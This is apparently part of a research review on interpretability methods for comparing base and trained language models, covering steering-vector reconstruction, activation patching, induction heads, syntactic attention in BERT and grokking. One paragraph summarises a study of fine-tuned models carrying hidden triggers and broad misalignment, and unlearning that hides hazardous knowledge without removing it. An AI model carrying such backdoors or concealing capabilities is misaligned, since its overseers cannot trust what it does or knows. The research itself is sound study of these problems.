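### New mechanisms or old ones?

Several of these results suggest that post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by trying to rebuild a thinking model from its base model. Developers train thinking models to work through a problem at length before answering.

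They first trained very small SAEs, with 5 to 15 entries, on the average activations of sentences from the thinking model's reasoning. Each entry stood for a type of step, such as checking a result. For each type, they then trained a steering vector that makes the base model take that kind of step.

In the combined system, the base model writes the answer. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the thinking model's activations determine which type of step is due, and the system adds the matching vector. The outcome is the share of the accuracy gap that steering recovers:

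recovery = (combined − base) / (thinking − base)

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for four models trained with RL and 11% for four trained by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning. The first average covers three mathematics tests. Averaging the same three for the SFT models gives about 8%. The fairest comparison is between three thinking models that share one base, Qwen2.5-32B:

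| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Further MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29% | 14% | 16% |

All three models had improved on the base by similar amounts, so the SFT models didn't simply have more improvement to make. The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is weaker because the RL and SFT models came from different bases, one of which was already specialised in mathematics.

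Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, and that SFT on another model's reasoning teaches new ones. The evidence for the claim about RL is stronger. Steering changed only about 5–12% of tokens, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the base model worse, so the thinking model's help in choosing when to steer was not enough without suitable directions in the base model. But the vectors were trained on the thinking model's next tokens, so they may carry some of what that model learned in training.

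Low recovery is harder to interpret because it could mean either that SFT created new mechanisms or that a single added direction is too crude to trigger existing ones, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. The 32-billion-parameter models also came from different developers, who used different data, so the contrast isn't purely between SFT and RL. Running the same procedure on the siblings trained by Shi and colleagues would remove much of that difference.

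In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, which avoids the artefacts of a trained dictionary. The fine-tuned models had learned hidden triggers, broad misalignment or subliminal preferences. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. In a second case study, most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

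A model can reuse its existing neurons and still develop new higher-level mechanisms. SFT could build a new type of reasoning step by connecting neurons whose individual functions stay the same. Shone and Dunlap also studied narrow fine-tuning, which may require less new structure than learning to reason like a stronger model. Chen and colleagues cite a similar example from preference training, in which DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxicity while leaving them in place.

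### Comparing models that aren't siblings

Crosscoders don't require a fork, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. A project by Anthropic's research fellows extended the method to unrelated models, including Llama and Qwen. According to Kassem and colleagues, the project's version reserves dictionary entries for each model and isolates large, stable differences in behaviour.

Such a list may be all that someone auditing a new model needs, but it can't show which training choice produced a difference. Suppose an entry for avoiding a political subject appears only in the Qwen model. The two developers used different pretraining text, tokenizers, architectures and post-training data, and the entry could come from any of these. If Qwen's own base model already has the entry, post-training didn't create it. Otherwise, the next step would be to post-train two copies of the base model,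 one with the conversations that mention the subject and one without them.

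## When does an internal difference explain a difference in behaviour?

Suppose post-training strengthens a group of attention heads and also makes the model better at remembering which object is in which box. The stronger heads may have caused the improvement, or post-training may have produced the two changes separately, in which case restoring the old heads would leave the improvement intact. Comparing the siblings' heads and test scores can't distinguish these cases, however many seeds the comparison includes, because the trained model would have stronger heads and better scores in both.

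### Mediation

When a cause has its effect by way of some intermediate variable, statisticians call that variable a mediator. Here the possible mediator is an internal structure. Let y(a, m) be the accuracy of a model that has the treatment a and whose structure is in state m. Let m(a) be the state the structure takes with the treatment, and m(∅) the state it takes without it. Then

total effect = E[y(a, m(a))] − E[y(∅, m(∅))]

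mediated effect = E[y(∅, m(a))] − E[y(∅, m(∅))]

The term y(∅, m(a)) describes an untreated model in which this one structure works as it does in the treated sibling. No training run produces such a model, but activation patching between siblings can imitate it. A researcher runs both models on the same prompt and replaces the output of the chosen heads in the untreated model with the output of the same heads in the treated model. The untreated model's remaining layers then finish the computation.

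In an invented example, the base model answers 40% of questions correctly, the tuned model answers 70%, and the base model with patched heads answers 60%. The total effect is 30 points and the mediated effect is 20, so two thirds of the improvement passes through the patched heads.

The researcher can also patch in the other direction. If copying the base model's head outputs into the tuned model lowers its accuracy from 70% to 55%, the second estimate of the mediated effect is 15 points. The two estimates differ because how much the heads contribute to accuracy depends on the rest of the model. Perhaps tuning also created a partial substitute for them.

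The shares of a behavioural difference that different structures explain needn't add up to 100%. If heads in layer 20 use the output of heads in layer 10, patching layer 20 also brings over improvements that began in layer 10. Patched separately, the two layers might recover 20 and 15 points, which add up to more than the whole difference.

All of this rests on several assumptions:

- The siblings share coordinates, as forks usually do after moderate training. Models trained from scratch need a fitted map first, and a poor map looks the same as a structure that doesn't matter.
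- The base model's later layers can use the patched activations. If they can't, low recovery doesn't show that the structure is unimportant.
- The patch moves only the structure in question. A head's output may contain other information that also helps with the task.
- The patched output does more than any replacement would. Patching equally many random heads tests this, as does patching the same heads from a fork trained for equally long on unrelated text.

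### Entity tracking in Llama and its forks

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, comparing Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Each model read seven statements such as "the apple is in box F" and then completed "Box F contains the". Llama got 66% right, and Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on user conversations, scored within a point of that. Goat and FLoat, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic, got 82%, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes.

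The researchers first identified 72 heads that Llama uses, in four groups. One group gathers information about each statement, a second finds the position of the right statement, a third passes that position on, and a fourth uses it to fetch the object. With every other head fixed at its average output, Llama still scored its full 66%. Using the same 72 heads, Goat scored 73% and FLoat 72%, while random sets of the same size scored almost nothing. The arithmetic forks therefore use Llama's circuit, and it works better in them, but they need more heads to reach 82%. A separate search in those forks found circuits of about 175 heads that included most of the original 72.

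Prakash and colleagues then patched head outputs from the arithmetic forks into Llama, one group of heads at a time. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama to the forks' accuracy, so by the formula above these heads mediate the entire 16-point effect. Patching the heads that pass on the position also produced a large gain.

The full recovery shows that the improvement reaches the model's output through the fetching heads, but not that training improved those heads. They come last in the circuit, so their output also reflects any improvement in the earlier heads or in how the model represents the objects. Copying the fetching heads' weights into Llama, instead of their outputs, would help separate these possibilities.

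Patching worked even for FLoat, where fine-tuning had adjusted all of the weights. This supports the assumption of shared coordinates. The finding that fine-tuning improves an existing mechanism also agrees with the later experiments that steered base models to reason, but it covers only one task and one base model.

### Checkpoints as siblings

Two checkpoints from the same run are also a matched pair, with the training between them as the treatment. Suites such as Pythia already provide many of these pairs. A researcher can follow a structure and a behaviour through training and see whether they appear at the same time.

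When an internal change and a behavioural change appear together during training, that is weak evidence that one causes the other, because nearly everything that improves with training is correlated across checkpoints. Even a sudden joint change can have a common cause. Suppose a kind of attention head and an ability both appear at step 1,000. The model may have just learned to combine information across layers, which made both possible. More checkpoints from the same run would date the change more precisely but couldn't rule out a common cause.

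Comparing a late checkpoint with the final one mixes the effect of more text with the effect of a lower learning rate, because most schedules lower the rate towards the end of training. While the rate is high, each update overshoots a little and the weights jitter around good values. Lowering it reduces the jitter, which can improve predictions and make internal structures cleaner. To separate the two effects, researchers can train two branches from the earlier checkpoint on the same batches, keeping the current rate in one and lowering it in the other. If the structure and the behaviour sharpen only in the branch with the lower rate, the extra text alone wasn't enough to sharpen either.

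*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to interpret timing. The researchers studied when steering vectors start to work on a model. At each checkpoint of an open model called Crystal, they ran pairs of prompts, one expressing an emotion and one not, and found the main direction along which the activations differed. They then added that direction to ten layers while the model wrote, and ChatGPT rated the emotion in the resulting text.

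Adding the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less strongly. The model could already express anger when prompted, so a model can have an ability before it can be steered towards using it. Before 48% of training, the anger direction looked like noise in every layer. By 68%, the later layers aligned strongly with it. She and colleagues suggest that steering starts to work once a concept becomes linearly separable in the activations.

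That may be right, but other differences between the checkpoints could also explain the result. The researchers briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on conversations before testing it, and later checkpoints may simply respond better to fine-tuning. They also added the direction at the same strength at every checkpoint, which could be too strong for one and too weak for another if the size of the activations changes during training. And if the estimated direction is noisy, steering will fail even in a model that has a usable direction. Adding the direction from a later checkpoint to an earlier one would test this last explanation, if the two are close enough to share coordinates.

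### Moving the onset of induction heads

Researchers can get stronger evidence than timing alone by changing the training so that the structure appears earlier, later or not at all. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) did this for a well-known structure in language models, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Maria Lopez" appears in a text and "Maria" comes up again later, the head attends to the token after the first "Maria" and makes "Lopez" more likely. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it.

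Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) describe the same overlap in timing in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*

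The window didn't match any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay. But nearly all the models had seen the same tokens in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. A few small models trained on other data did show the same pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also discusses the possible confound described above, that learning to combine layers produced both changes.

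To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a key vector for each earlier token. In the altered models, each head h could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new keyⱼ = σ(αʰ) kⱼ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets the number αʰ, and σ(αʰ) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can find "the token that came after Maria" without relying on an earlier layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now develop in-context learning and deeper models should develop it sooner, and both happened.

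The reasoning resembles what economists call an instrumental variable, a change that should affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. That condition may not hold here, because mixed keys give every head information about the previous token, which could also help other mechanisms. Deleting induction heads from finished models gave further support. In small models without feed-forward blocks, the deletions removed almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues considered the deletion results only suggestive for small models with feed-forward blocks, and had no deletion results for their largest models.

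### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Later work suggests that the answer depends on what "in-context learning" means. Many researchers use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which the model handles a new case of a task after seeing several examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode a compact summary of the task, such as "give the capital of this country".

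They found the function-vector heads with a mediation test inside a single model. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average ā on prompts with correct examples:

score = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head output = ā) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

The correct examples play the part of the treatment, and the score is the part of their effect that one head can restore.

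Yin and Steinhardt found that, across 12 models, deleting function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than deleting induction heads did. Deleting induction heads also did some harm, but each kind of head tends to have a raised score on the measure used to identify the other. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, deleting induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little harm as deleting random heads. On the measure of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues had used, deleting induction heads did more harm than deleting function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

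In Pythia's training checkpoints, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads may help function-vector heads develop. Deleting heads from a finished model can't test this, because the function-vector heads have already formed by then.

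Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea during training. They trained two 1-billion-parameter siblings on the same text, using Pythia's configuration. For one sibling, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could predict, which was 31.7% of the tokens. If "ice cream" has already appeared in a passage, for example, the "cream" after a later "ice" doesn't count towards the loss.

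As intended, the treatment made the model worse at repeating random sequences. At the end of training, its accuracy was 66% lower than its sibling's, in relative terms. A placebo ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that leaving out this many tokens would lower accuracy whichever tokens they were. At step 5,000, accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 13.3% for the treated model, and 93.5% for a third model with equally many tokens left out at random.

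The researchers then gave the two main models 34 few-shot tasks that can't be solved by copying, such as translating a word. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. The researchers also tested the models with examples that never contained the right answer.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary training | Copying removed from the loss |
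|---|---|---|
| Answer may appear in the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Answer never appears in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ability also emerged at a similar point in training in both models, although the treated one never went through the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues described. That counts against the sudden change being necessary. The treated model's lead in the second row is harder to interpret. A model with a strong tendency to copy may pick a wrong answer from the examples, so the treated model could be ahead because it copies fewer wrong answers, rather than because it is better at the tasks themselves.

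The treated model still had some induction heads, but they were fewer and weaker, so a small amount of induction might be enough to serve as a stepping stone. A stricter version also left out tokens that near-copies would predict, such as the same word with and without a leading space, and this cut repetition accuracy by 89%. When the examples didn't include the answer, this model beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a clear difference, but it did worse on most tasks in the standard test. The main comparison has one seed per condition, but Şahin and colleagues found similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters.

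Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short random sequences followed by exact copies to the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, keeping compute equal and using three seeds. In the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network than in siblings trained on natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had the earlier and stronger induction peaks. The copies did not consistently improve few-shot learning at any size. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the largest natural-text model did best.

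Sabry and Belz also deleted the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At 1 billion parameters, this lowered the score on those simple tasks by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 14.5% in the model trained with copies. Deleting random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. They conclude that a training method can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more. These figures may overstate the role of induction, since some of the deleted heads could also have been function-vector heads. The copies also replaced natural text, and the models trained on them predicted ordinary text slightly worse, which might have cancelled a small benefit.

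Induction heads have a well-supported causal role in predicting repeated text, which accounts for much of the drop in loss later in a passage. For few-shot tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, large models seem to depend mainly on other heads, and they can learn such tasks even when their induction is much weaker.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Another intervention during training concerned attention heads in BERT that attend from a word to a grammatically related one, such as from "chased" to "ball" in "the dog chased a ball". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) called this pattern syntactic attention structure and measured it by how often attention alone picks out the word that another word depends on.

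Evidence from finished models conflicts on whether syntactic attention is important. Earlier researchers had found that removing the heads responsible for it did more damage than removing others. But across the 25 MultiBERTs, which differ only in seed, the strength of the pattern had no clear relationship with loss or with scores on BLiMP, a grammar test. Naomi Saphra, who worked on the study, discusses both results in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. The seeds may differ too little in syntactic attention for any effect to show. Removing heads can also mislead, as it can with class-selective neurons, because even a vestigial structure may be entangled with the rest of the network.

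The history of training was clearer. Around step 20,000, syntactic attention rose abruptly in each of three seeds while the loss dropped steeply, and BLiMP scores jumped soon afterwards. To find out whether the first change led to the second, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L(hidden words) + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically connected words, and the sum covers all such pairs. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. They compared the siblings after 100,000 steps, with three seeds each. They fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

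| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention prevented both its rise and the jump in grammatical ability, while encouraging it made both come earlier. Together with the order of events, these results are good evidence that the attention pattern contributes to grammatical ability. The comparison across seeds had not provided this evidence.

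Chen and colleagues call the syntactic attention pattern necessary, which is a little too strong for grammar as a whole. On BLiMP, a model chooses between two sentences, so guessing scores 0.50, and models trained with a penalty on the pattern still scored 0.67. They must have learned some grammar another way. The penalty may also do more than remove the pattern, since it discourages attention between related words whatever the model would have used that attention for. Penalising attention between unrelated words at similar distances would show how much of the damage comes from restricting attention in general.

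Encouraging syntactic attention throughout training left BLiMP unchanged and made the other two scores much worse. Suppressing it for only 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which a model learns sooner when the penalty suppresses syntactic attention.

The timing of the intervention also had its own effects. The worst models came from switching the penalty off while that other strategy was emerging. A sibling whose treatment stopped at a different time may therefore do badly because of the switch itself, regardless of what the treatment did to the structure.

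### When the structure comes before the behaviour

Syntactic attention appeared shortly before the ability it supports, but the gap can be much longer. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) studied small networks that add two numbers modulo 97. These networks grok, meaning they first memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, start to solve new ones.

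In the trained networks, each useful neuron's weights rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number increases. The phase of the wave in the neuron's output weights equals the sum of the phases for the two inputs, which makes the neuron useful for addition. Swaroop took checkpoints from when the networks had memorised 99% of their training examples but got 0% of new ones right. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves, keeping only the main frequency and the phases. The rebuilt networks solved 85% of new problems on average across 15 seeds. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, the level of chance.

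Much of the algorithm was in the weights long before it affected behaviour. The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay can't explain the later jump in accuracy. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have dated the structure far too late. Other networks, trained with 30% of their labels wrong, never learned the ability. Their final accuracy was 0.4%, yet the rebuilt versions reached 95.8%. The structure was present but not enough to produce the ability, because the rest of the weights overwhelmed its effect.

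Some of the rebuilt networks' accuracy comes from the rebuilding itself, because perfect waves are cleaner than anything the network had learned. When Swaroop also kept the learned amplitudes and biases, the rebuilt networks from the memorisation stage scored only between 37% and 63%. The method can also miss an algorithm that is present. Siblings using tanh activations learned the task almost perfectly, but their rebuilt versions scored about 1%, apparently because their phases follow a slightly different rule.
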